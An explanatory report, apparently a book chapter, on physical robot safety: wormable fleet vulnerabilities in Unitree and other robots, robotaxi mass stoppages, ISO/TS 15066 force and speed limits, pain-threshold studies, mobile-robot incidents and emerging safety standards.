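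Laflamme tested the spread on two robots in one room, which is evidence only that it can pass from one G1 to another. The longer chain is a fair inference, because the third robot would presumably run the same software as the second. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, says the real-world reach is unclear but worries about warehouses and campuses with dozens of G1s close together.

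How far such an attack spreads depends mostly on where the robots are. One infection might reach all 40 vulnerable G1s in a warehouse, but if they were in 40 separate laboratories, it would stop at the first unless somebody carried or walked a robot to another site. At about $20,000 each, many G1s are probably still in laboratories. Each infected robot could still do considerable harm, because a G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg) and Laflamme warns that an intruder could turn off its collision detection.

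The attack also relied on Unitree's cloud server to spread, because each new robot required its own secret key from that server. The demonstrated attack therefore stopped working when Unitree began checking ownership in July 2026, as The Hacker News reports. Because the keys came from a central service, the company could block that route without touching the robots.

Makris and another researcher, Kevin Finisterre, had already disclosed a different wormable flaw in September 2025. It affected two of Unitree's four-legged robots and two of its humanoids. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) traces it to software that the four models share, so even in a mixed fleet of those models, every robot would have been exposed.

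### Two fleets that stopped

Researchers found the Shark and Unitree flaws before any known criminal did. The best-documented real-world cases of robots failing at the same time involve driverless taxis, and no attacker is known to have caused them.

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving calls about taxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. Police said that nobody was hurt. But a Chinese account written a hundred days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

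According to the same article, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. That would explain why so many stopped together, and a passenger recalled that customer service had blamed a network fault, but the police reported only a system failure. A lost connection is the most likely explanation, but it remains unconfirmed. Baidu had still not published the cause or its repairs by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) described a partial return to service in the suburbs.

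If it is right, each car did roughly what its designers intended for one car in trouble. That response is far more disruptive when a hundred taxis stop in traffic lanes at once, because together they can clog a city's ring roads. The failure also affected companies whose cars had kept driving, because China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April and resumed only after an industry-wide safety review, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports.

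In San Francisco, the shared weak point was Waymo's remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road, adding to the jams. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

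Perrow's theory fits this case much better than the Shark flaw. The power cut, the cautious rule and the limited staff were each manageable alone, but together they caused the trouble. An engineer who tested one car at one dark junction would have found nothing wrong. The robotaxis also got in each other's way. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a company that manages each car separately.

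### Dividing the fleet

Separate credentials are the most direct answer to the Shark and Yarbo flaws. If each robot has its own password or certificate, and the server accepts it only for that robot, a thief who takes one apart gains access to that robot alone. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), a public record of the Yarbo flaw, warns that removing the shared password would not be enough, because any valid login could still reach every mower until the server checked permissions for each device.

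Yarbo (2026) has since retired the old shared passwords and says it is building credentials that it can replace or cancel one machine at a time. Separate credentials are more work to administer, because the company must issue, track and renew thousands of them, and its repair staff lose the convenience of one password for every robot. Yarbo also had to switch off some of its remote diagnostic links while it made the changes. Separate credentials don't protect against an intruder who controls the maker's own server, because that server has authority over every robot.

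Staged updates protect against the maker's mistakes. A company with 1,000 robots might send new software to 10 of them, wait a few days, and then send it to the rest. If the update disables every robot that receives it, the company loses the use of 10 robots instead of 1,000. The delay is most harmful when the update repairs a security flaw, because the other 990 robots stay vulnerable during the trial and attackers may study the repair to learn what it fixes. A trial can also miss faults with rare triggers, so ten taxis could run new software without problems for a week and still freeze at the next power cut.

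Releasing updates in stages also doesn't help if an attacker can send updates directly. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, a US government advisory, describes flaws in a popular range of vacuums that could have let an attacker do this.

Suppose instead that the thousand robots run four unrelated programs, 250 robots to each, and each program has a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that exposes all its robots. The average is still 10 robot takeovers a year. The chance of losing all 1,000 falls from 1% to one in 100 million, but the chance of losing at least 250 rises from 1% to nearly 4%. Varied software therefore makes incidents smaller but more frequent, which is an improvement only if the city can cope with 250 rogue robots.

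Variety is also expensive, because the maker has to write, test and repair four programs. If each gets a quarter of the attention, the 1% may rise. The calculation also fails if the four share a component or a cloud service, which they may do without anyone noticing. Buying from several makers is probably a more realistic way to get variety, though the buyer then has to train staff on several systems.

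Running a robot locally, without the cloud, removes the most coupling. A vacuum cleaner that works this way keeps its map and camera images in the house, but the owner can't start it from the office and the maker can't repair it quickly, as SharkNinja did with its robots in July.

A Chinese mandatory standard, in near-final draft since June 2026, would require self-driving systems to handle a lost connection with their own onboard software rather than rely on remote staff. Each car would need more computing and testing, because finding a safe place to pull over is harder than stopping on the spot. There would also be fewer human checks. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution, but it responded to the power cut by giving the cars more information about outages so that they could proceed "more decisively". Any error in how the new software handles dark junctions will affect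 every car that has it. Waymo also used its connection that day to tell the fleet to pull over and park, which it could not have done if the cars had no link.

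## Physical strength: force, speed and mass

A network flaw can expose thousands of robots at once, but the harm each one then does depends on its body. Engineers can calculate part of that harm in advance from the robot's force, speed and mass.

### How a moving robot injures people

The simplest injury is an impact, in which a moving arm hits someone for a fraction of a second and the limb or person moves away. If a wall, a table or another part of the machine keeps the body from moving, the arm clamps it instead, and the motors may keep squeezing until somebody stops them. Kenji Urada died this way at the Kawasaki plant in 1981. Clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park and colleagues, 2019).

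The robot's shape also matters, because the effect on flesh depends on pressure, which is force divided by area. A push of 100 newtons (N), about the weight of a 10 kg sack, produces 10 N/cm² if a flat pad spreads it over 10 cm², but 1,000 N/cm² if the corner of a bracket concentrates it on 0.1 cm².

Robot-related deaths at work are rare. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Larry Layne (2023) counted 41 over 26 years, in a country with roughly 5,000 workplace deaths a year. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues cite only 33 American deaths and injuries combined over 30 years, so their figure must leave out many cases. In most of Layne's cases, a stationary robot struck the victim while operating under its own power, often during maintenance.

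*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that American employers filed from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mostly caused amputated fingers or fractures of the head and torso. The 23 with mobile robots mostly caused fractures of the legs and feet. The reports exclude less severe injuries and states that run their own safety agencies. To tell from these counts whether robots have become safer, we would also need to know how many hours people spent near them.

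### The speed limit

Factories have traditionally used fences to keep people away from robots. Power and force limiting allows a robot to work near people by keeping the force and pressure of any contact below set limits. ISO's technical specification *Collaborative robots* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016) lists limits for each region of the body and gives a formula for converting the force limit into a speed limit.

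The formula treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. It uses five quantities:

- v is the speed at which the robot approaches, in metres per second (if the person is moving too, it is the closing speed).
- m_R is the robot's effective mass in kilograms, meaning the part of its mass that counts in a collision in that direction.
- m_H is the effective mass of the body part.
- k is the stiffness of the flesh, in newtons per metre of compression.
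- F_max is the largest force allowed on that body part.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation, which runs as follows:

1. Before contact, the body part is still and the robot has kinetic energy ½ m_R v².
2. The flesh compresses until the robot and the body part move at one common speed, u. Total momentum stays the same, so m_R v = (m_R + m_H) u.
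3. At that moment the two together have less kinetic energy than the robot had at the start. Substituting for u gives the difference: ½ v² × m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).
4. The missing energy is now in the compressed flesh. A spring under force F stores F² / 2k.
5. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its limit, and solving for v gives the speed limit:

v ≤ (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

The force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, so the limit is the same whether the robot then bounces off or stops.

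*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values. The hand and fingers have a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The chest has the same force limit, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. These force limits apply to sustained contact. For contact lasting less than half a second, the specification doubles them to 280 N, but it does not allow this increase for the skull or face.

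For a hand and a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg, the first part of the formula is 280 / √75,000, or about 1.02. The second is √(1/5 + 1/0.6), or about 1.37. Multiplied together, they give 1.40 m/s, a brisk walking pace. The other cases work the same way:

| Body part, free to move | Limit with a 5 kg robot | Limit with a 50 kg robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1.40 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| Chest | 0.84 m/s | 0.38 m/s |

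Making the robot ten times heavier lowers the limit by only 5% for the hand but by 55% for the chest. The lighter of the two colliding objects largely determines the result. A hand is so light that even a small robot knocks it aside almost at once, so extra robot mass adds little to the force. A chest hardly moves, so its flesh absorbs much more of the robot's energy. Reducing an arm's mass from 50 kg to 5 kg therefore makes a collision much safer for a worker's chest but barely changes the risk to the hands.

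### When the hand can't move away

The result for the hand holds only if the hand is free to move. At 1.33 m/s, a 50 kg robot carries about 44 joules of kinetic energy, and the flesh of the hand absorbs only about half a joule before the hand is moving as fast as the robot. The robot keeps nearly all the rest, and if there is a bench just behind the hand, the robot reaches it with that energy.

For a clamped body part, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m_H as infinite because the body part can't recoil, so the term 1/m_H disappears. With the sustained force limit of 140 N, the speed limit for a clamped hand is 0.23 m/s for the 5 kg robot and 0.07 m/s for the 50 kg one, so robot mass affects the speed limit even more than it did for the chest.

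The specification halves the allowed force for clamping but does not change the hand's mass. That would let the 50 kg robot move at 0.66 m/s, about nine times too fast. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues also treat a clamped body part as infinitely heavy in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, so this seems to be a gap in the specification rather than one group's reading of it.

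### Where the force limits come from

The allowed speed is proportional to F_max, so an error in the force limit causes the same percentage error in the speed limit. Part of the evidence for the force limits comes from researchers at the University of Mainz, who pressed a small metal probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body until they reported pain. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) paid for the work and summarised the results in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. Pain thresholds varied widely from person to person. On the pad of the index finger, half of the subjects felt pain by 58 N, the most sensitive tenth by 35 N, and the least sensitive tenth not until 102 N or more. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 bruises.

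This study seems to have supplied only the pressure limits, although people often trace all the limits to it. The force limits for blunt contact came from a survey of older literature, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022). *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) reports that nobody had verified those limits in experiments on people. Behrens works at the Fraunhofer IFF institute, which has its own replacement limits to offer, but the specification itself also states that it rests on little data and that its values may be revised.

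Fraunhofer's replacements come from tests on 112 people at 28 body sites. For clamping, an operator turned a crank to press a probe against the subject, who used a hand switch to release the load at the first slight pain. For impacts, the team swung a weight of 6.5 or 16.5 kg at the subject, usually raising the speed by 0.05 m/s each time, until the subject said stop. Subjects wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense up before the impact.

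The study proposes an impact limit of 250 N for the back of the hand, close to the current 280 N, but only 110 N for the breastbone. With a limit of 110 N, the speed limits in the chest example fall from 0.84 and 0.38 m/s to 0.33 and 0.15 m/s. If Fraunhofer is right, the current chest limit lets a robot move about two and a half times as fast as it should.

Even at these lower limits, about three people in four would feel some pain, because Fraunhofer set them at the 75th percentile of the subjects' pain thresholds, the same percentile as the specification's pressure limits. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that pain began below the specification's limits.

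Injury seems to require more force than pain. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at roughly three times the force at which pain starts, and their own tests injured nobody. Han and colleagues tested subjects up to the most pain they could bear, which was above the specification's limits, and saw minor bruises in very few of them. The limits therefore probably protect healthy adults from injury by blunt parts, though they allow some pain.

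The specification's force limits may not protect people unlike those tested. DGUV warns that the Mainz results don't readily apply to sick people, and both studies tested adults of working age, so they offer little guidance for robots that work around toddlers or frail patients. Fraunhofer's doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might disturb vital nerves, yet the specification allows a brief force of 300 N on the neck, more than on the chest.

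Contact size is another weak point. Zanella and colleagues reason that a robot touching twice the area can apply twice the force at the same pressure, and so move twice as fast. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed three square probes, 7, 14 and 24 mm wide, against the arms and hands of 11 men. At all six sites, the 14 mm probe needed the most force to cause pain. Just above the elbow, the averages were 20 N for the 7 mm probe, 64 N for the 14 mm probe and 32 N for the 24 mm probe. The sample was small and the researchers can't yet explain the result, but it is reason enough for designers to test a wider contact before claiming extra speed for it.

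### The same arm hits harder in some places

The effective mass of a robot changes as its arm moves. A garden gate swings easily if someone pushes it at right angles, but it doesn't move if they push its edge towards the hinge, although its weight is the same. The position of every joint in a robot arm has a similar effect. The specification simplifies the calculation by adding half the mass of the moving parts to the full mass of the load, whatever the arm's position.

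Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured the impact force of two collaborative arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa. They drove the arms down onto a force gauge at different places and at speeds from 0.20 to 0.40 m/s, and made 934 measurements. The same arm at the same speed could hit more than twice as hard in one part of its workspace as in another. It hit hardest low down and close to its base.

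The specification's simplified formula was too strict at some positions of the arm and too lenient at others. With the 140 N limit for a clamped hand, it allows the UR10e to move at up to 0.13 m/s everywhere. At a point 0.8 m out from the base and 0.4 m above it, the arm could safely have moved at 0.16 m/s. Elsewhere the formula seriously underestimated the force, and a company that relied on it would have exceeded the limit without knowing.

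Svarny and colleagues propose measuring the force instead. They measured it at nine positions and three speeds, then fitted a curve to predict the force at other positions and speeds. The worst underestimate was 9.3%, so they suggest adding 10% to every prediction. A company would have to repeat the measurements for each robot, direction of movement and safety setting.

After the first contact, the KUKA stayed against the gauge and shuddered, whereas the UR10e's controller made it spring back, so it never clamped anything. The higher limit of 280 N could therefore apply to the UR10e, which would allow 0.36 m/s at the same point, nearly three times the formula's speed. But this figure depends on the software that makes the arm spring back. Olivier Laflamme has warned that an intruder could turn off the Unitree G1's collision detection, which suggests how a robot could lose that protection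 while still moving at the higher speed.

### A weak arm with a knife

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a lightweight, 14 kg robot arm to work next to people. DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) describes tests in which the arm hit dummies at the crash-test facility of Germany's automobile club. The tests indicated a very low risk of injury from blunt impacts, and DLR confirmed this by having the arm hit people at up to 2.5 m/s.

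DLR researchers later gave the arm sharp tools. *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) reports the study. The tools included a scalpel, a kitchen knife, scissors and a screwdriver (Beciri, 2010, *Are robots with knives around humans a good idea*). In one test the kitchen knife moved at 0.25 m/s, a tenth of the speed of the fastest blunt impacts. With no collision response, it sank 35 mm into a block of silicone with a force of 220 N, less than the specification allows for a brief blunt blow to the chest. The team also tried detecting the collision and stopping the robot, and one of the test targets was Haddadin's own arm, according to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*.

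The speed formula doesn't rule this out because it contains no term for sharpness, so a designer would have to use the pressure limits instead. Fraunhofer's proposed limits for clamping by a fairly narrow part range from 40 to 170 N/cm², depending on the body site. If a blade touches the skin over a hundredth of a square centimetre, a force of 2 N produces a pressure above all of these limits. That is about the weight of an apple, and any useful arm can exert it.

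Roberta Nelson Shea, who was in charge of technical compliance at the robot maker Universal Robots, used the same example when introducing the specification in 2016. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), she said that using a "wimpy" robot to handle a knife is not acceptable without a guard.

ISO has since built this reasoning into ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot installations. Under the 2025 revision, only an application can count as collaborative, not a robot on its own. The application includes the tool, the load, the task and the surroundings. Zanella and colleagues explain that the revision adopts the force limits from the 2016 specification unchanged but drops the idea of a collaborative robot, because people who believe a robot is safe by design may neglect other precautions.

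A label on the arm would be of little use because the formula depends on facts the manufacturer doesn't know when it ships the arm. The load adds to the effective mass, the task determines which body part is likely to be in the way, and a nearby bench can prevent that part from recoiling.

Assessing safety by application works well in a factory, where a company installs an arm for one job and can test that job. It is much harder with a general-purpose robot, whose owner may ask it to fold laundry and then slice bread. Someone would have to test every task or restrict the robot to tasks that have passed.

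### The Figure AI lawsuit

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleges that he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure dismissed him days after the most serious of these warnings. Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

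The formula isn't enough to settle who is right, but it gives some sense of scale. The specification sets the pain limit for the forehead at 130 N and assumes a stiffness of 150 N/mm and an effective mass of 4.4 kg. A robot limb with an effective mass of 5 kg should then move no faster than 0.22 m/s near a person's head. At 2 m/s, an ordinary speed for a swinging human arm, the force would be about nine times the limit. Almost any humanoid that moves at human speed would therefore exceed the pain limit for the head. The gash in the door doesn't establish the far stronger claim that the robot could fracture a skull, because a hard edge can cut sheet steel with a force that would be much less dangerous through a padded forearm.

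### Design limits and what they cost

The simplest way to limit the force is to slow the robot down, but this can greatly reduce the amount of work it does. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a small research arm. If it is known that the robot can hit only a hand, that the hand is free to move, and what the robot's effective mass is in every position, the limit averages 2.2 m/s. If none of this is known, the limit has to allow for the robot clamping a face, and it drops to 0.10 m/s. A one-metre movement then takes ten seconds instead of about half a second.

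Sensors can recover some of the lost time. Lucci and colleagues use a camera to track the worker and let the arm move faster the further away the worker is, as long as the arm can slow to a safe contact speed in time. The arm's safety then depends on the camera and the software.

Low moving mass reduces harm even when the software fails. Lucci and colleagues note that ABB's small two-armed YuMi robot meets the force limits at full speed, but each of its arms can lift only about half a kilogram. Any load an arm picks up adds fully to its moving mass. If an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg picks up a 10 kg box, its speed limit near a person's chest falls from 0.84 to 0.54 m/s.

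Compliant joints have springs between the motors and the limbs. In the first instant of a collision, the person feels mainly the inertia of the limb, because the springs have not yet transmitted much force from the motor and gears. The springs also make the arm less precise, because it wobbles after a quick movement and sags under a load. They also store energy and can release it suddenly. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons a robot that looks soft can still hurt someone.

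Software can imitate a compliant joint. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi programmed simulated arms to respond to a push as if they were lighter, then used the lower mass in the formula to justify a higher speed. This doesn't make the hardware less precise, but the controller must react while the flesh is still compressing. For hard blows to the head, that may be impossible. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2008) report that even instant collision detection would not have reduced the injury measures at the arm inertias they considered. Simulated compliance also isn't inherently safe design, because a software fault or an intruder can disable it and leave the arm's real mass moving at the higher speed.

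Padding reduces the stiffness of the contact. If an arm covered with a 25 N/mm pad hits a hand, the pad and the flesh compress together, and their combined stiffness is about 19 N/mm, compared with 75 N/mm for the hand alone. This doubles the speed limit. However, the pad compresses by 11 mm at 280 N, so a pad thinner than that would bottom out and protect the hand much less. Padding also adds weight (a protective skin on Svarny and colleagues' UR10e weighed 1.8 kg), and it can't cover working parts such as fingertips and blades.

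Capping the torque of the motors limits how hard a robot can squeeze, but it does much less to reduce the force of the first blow, which comes mainly from mass and speed. The KUKA arm had a related setting, the outside torque it would tolerate at any joint. When Svarny and colleagues lowered it from 30 to 10 newton-metres, the peak impact force fell by only about 5%. A cap is most useful against clamping, but that is also where it most restricts the work a robot can do. An arm that can push with no more than 140 N in any direction can't lift more than about 14 kg. A care robot that lifts an 80 kg patient has to supply nearly 800 N, more than five times the sustained force that the specification allows on a chest. Such a robot has to be strong enough to crush someone, so its safety has to depend on the sensors and software that control its strength.

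## Mobility: where a robot can go and whom it can reach

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor, however strong, can hurt only people who come within its reach. A mobile robot can approach people who may not know it is there, and its strength or a fault can then hurt them.

Reach, mobility and dexterity are easily confused. Reach is the space an arm can sweep without moving its base. Mobility is the set of places a machine can travel to. Dexterity is what it can do with objects, such as turning a key. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision, uses one term, "maximum space", for both reach and mobility. For an arm, this is the volume that its moving parts, tool and load can sweep. For a mobile platform, it is everywhere the platform could theoretically travel.

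A fixed arm with a reach of 1.3 metres covers about 5 square metres of floor. On a wheeled base that travels at 5 km/h for two hours, it could in theory end up anywhere in an area of 314 square kilometres. In practice, walls, stairs and kerbs stop it much sooner, and a doorstep may confine a robot vacuum. A dexterous robot can get past some barriers, for example by working a door handle to leave a room.

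### People exposed per hour

Mobility raises harm mainly by exposing more people and by taking the machine away from fences and supervision. A rough comparison of three machines shows how much the exposure can differ. It counts people as exposed when they are within a metre of the machine, and it rests on these invented assumptions:

- A technician enters a fenced arm's enclosure once per eight-hour shift and stays for 12 minutes with the power on.
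- A warehouse vehicle travels at 5 km/h and passes a worker every 200 metres. There are 30 workers on the shift.
- A pavement delivery robot travels at the same speed and passes a pedestrian every 20 metres.
- Each pass lasts three seconds.

| Machine | Encounters per hour | Person-minutes of exposure per hour | Different people in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced arm | 0.125 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Warehouse vehicle | 25 | 1.25 | 30 |
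| Pavement delivery robot | 250 | 12.5 | up to 2,000 |

Which column matters depends on the fault. If a motor can run out of control at any moment, the time people spend nearby matters most, and the warehouse vehicle is slightly safer than the arm. If the robot might misjudge a gap, each pass is another chance to hurt someone, and the delivery robot has 2,000 times as many chances as the arm, though a factory arm will usually do far more damage when it hits someone.

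The technician has been trained and knows where the stop button is, whereas the pedestrian may be a toddler or a blind person, and there may be nobody nearby who knows how to stop the robot. Mobility can prolong an incident as well as cause one, because somebody has to find the robot before they can stop it.

### Incidents near the public

The table leaves out people whom a robot harms without coming near them. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people, all inside the bus, were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The harm came from the robot being in the road and had almost nothing to do with its force or mass.

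*Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reports that the robot left before the police arrived. Its operator, Starship Technologies, counters that the robot's data showed it moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in an incident database.

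At an amusement park in China's Xinjiang region, a Unitree G1 humanoid was performing martial arts when a kindergarten boy leaned in close and its spinning kick hit him in the stomach. He was reportedly not seriously hurt. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". That may well be true, but it is hardly reassuring, because a kick that is harmless on an empty stage becomes dangerous when a crowd moves close. A rope and a steward would probably have prevented the injury.

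Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons. This looks low, because a 5 kg leg moving at about 0.3 m/s, much slower than a spinning kick, would exert that force on an adult's chest according to the collision formula used for factory robots. Lim also describes a G1 that injured a child with its arm while dancing at a festival in Shanxi in March, and a robot that left its track at a sports event and ran into a spectator.

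Other reports involve less harm or unproven claims. Several Coco delivery robots blocked a Chicago pavement in late August 2026. The company said a deployment error had made them all reroute at once as they left their station. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) mentions no injuries. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), a woman in Tempe, Arizona, is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down in 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant. Cortright's *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (2026) adds that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue over an alleged collision with another company's robot.

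We can't calculate an injury rate from these stories, or from the workplace counts, without knowing how many hours people spend near the robots. The American severe-injury reports don't help, because they cover only employers' own workers and would miss a child at a show or a passenger on a bus. However, nobody has reported a broken part or an intruder in the Tallinn, Xinjiang or Chicago cases.

### Stopping safely

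A safe state is a condition in which a machine endangers nobody, and which it can enter after a fault. A fixed arm usually has one because brakes clamp its joints and hold it in place when the power goes off, although anyone it has already pinned remains trapped.

A walking robot has no such state while it is upright, because it needs its motors to balance. If somebody cuts the power, it falls. Suppose a humanoid is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 70 kg and has its centre of mass halfway up:

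1. Falling flat lowers its centre of mass by 0.85 metres. This releases 70 × 9.81 × 0.85, or about 584 joules.
2. If it topples stiffly, like a uniform pole pivoting at the foot, its head reaches the ground at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 m/s.

A 50 kg factory robot moving at the speed limit for contact with a free hand carries about 44 joules, so the fall involves 13 times as much energy. A humanoid whose joints go limp would crumple instead, and its head would probably land more slowly, but it would still be unsafe to stand next to. Universal Robots, which makes fixed arms and so competes with humanoid makers, points out that a person may be unable to dodge a humanoid that falls behind them.

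A drone that loses power also falls, but from a greater height. Ignoring air resistance, a 2 kg drone falling from 30 metres hits the ground at about 24 m/s with about 589 joules of energy, nearly the same energy as the falling humanoid.

The humanoid could kneel or sit before it switches off, but that requires a second or two of working motors, computing and battery, and one of these may have failed. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, describes an algorithm that predicts a fall more than one second ahead and a library of "self-protective" movements that a robot can choose from as it falls. As the name suggests, these movements are meant to protect the robot, and the landing that damages it least may not be the safest for a child standing beside it.

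A more reliable solution is a body that stays upright without power, such as one on a wide wheeled base. But such a robot can't climb stairs or cross rough ground, which is often why designers choose legs.

A stable robot can still be dangerous if it stops in the wrong place. In March 2026, robotaxis in Wuhan froze in traffic lanes. A delivery robot that stops halfway across a road poses a similar hazard.

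### Standards for robots that balance

Existing factory standards left out mobile robots that balance actively. In its 2025 proposal for a new standard, ISO explains that ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not address the risks of mobility. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for personal-care robots, does not address industrial settings.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers ground robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was a committee draft, and national experts were still commenting on the text. The next steps are normally a wider enquiry draft, approval and publication. A separate second part is planned on installing such robots for particular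 jobs.

The revision of ISO 13482 is further along. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that carry people and robots that assist them physically. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, widens this to service robots in personal and commercial use. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed it at that stage, and it had not yet replaced the 2014 edition.

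None of these projects is a good fit for a humanoid that dances at an amusement park. ISO 25785-1 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current first part of ISO 10218, doesn't apply where the public has access either. That leaves the service-robot standard, but the specialised work on balance is going into ISO 25785-1, which won't cover the show. ISO 25785-1 also excludes flying robots.

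Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to produce those standards by 2028. Xinhua also reports that on 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety. These are plans to write standards, so the requirements don't exist yet.

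### What researchers study

For the 2025 review, researchers at the University of Szeged in Hungary searched three databases for work on humanoid safety from 2021 onwards and narrowed 3,973 records to 121 studies. Ten of these dated from 2021 and 50 from 2025, although the last search was in early October of that year.

Physical safety received the most attention, especially sensing people in time to avoid them, softening collisions, and handling falls and broken parts. Ethical and social questions came second, and cybersecurity and standards received the least attention. The review also cites an earlier survey of human–robot collaboration in which more than half of the studies named no safety standard and a quarter reported no safety measures during their experiments.

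The review only briefly covers where a robot should be allowed to go, and treats this mostly as a navigation problem in which the robot must recognise hazardous areas. But in Tallinn the question was whether the robot should have been in the road. The review may understate the work on this, since it covers only peer-reviewed papers in English and companies keep much of their safety research private. It also did not grade the quality of the studies, so the large number on physical safety doesn't mean that researchers have solved the problem.

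### Limits on speed, place and shutdown

In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry mainly about hijacked robots that combine mobility with dexterity and onboard AI, but several of the limits they suggest would apply to any mobile robot.

The simplest safeguard is a speed cap near people, for example on gardening and housekeeping robots. Stopping distance rises faster than speed. A robot that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² needs about 1 metre to stop from 1.5 m/s, but more than 3 metres from 3 m/s. A balancing robot may need longer, because braking hard can tip it over. However, slower isn't always safer. A delivery robot crossing a 10-metre road is in traffic for about 7 seconds at 1.5 m/s, but 20 seconds at 0.5 m/s.

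A second kind of limit restricts where the robot can go. ISO's draft vocabulary allows for markers on floors and walls and for software limits in the robot's internal map. With software limits, the robot compares its estimated position with the boundary on the map and turns back when it gets there. These limits cost little and are easy to change. After the Tallinn collision, Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated, in effect creating a no-go zone. But the method fails if the position estimate is wrong, and on a narrow pavement an error of one metre can put the robot in the road.

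Vermeer and colleagues also propose radio boundaries. A transmitter at a refinery or near an aircraft would broadcast a keep-away signal, and every mobile robot would have to carry a receiver that responds to it. The robot wouldn't need to determine its exact location. But somebody would have to install the transmitters, and a fake one could steer robots or trap them, so the signal would need authentication like any other command. The paper also suggests keep-out zones around especially vulnerable sites and groups of people.

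For a robot that is already malfunctioning, it sets out an order of priorities:

1. Avoid people.
2. Avoid critical infrastructure.
3. Move to a safe shutdown area and wait for repair.

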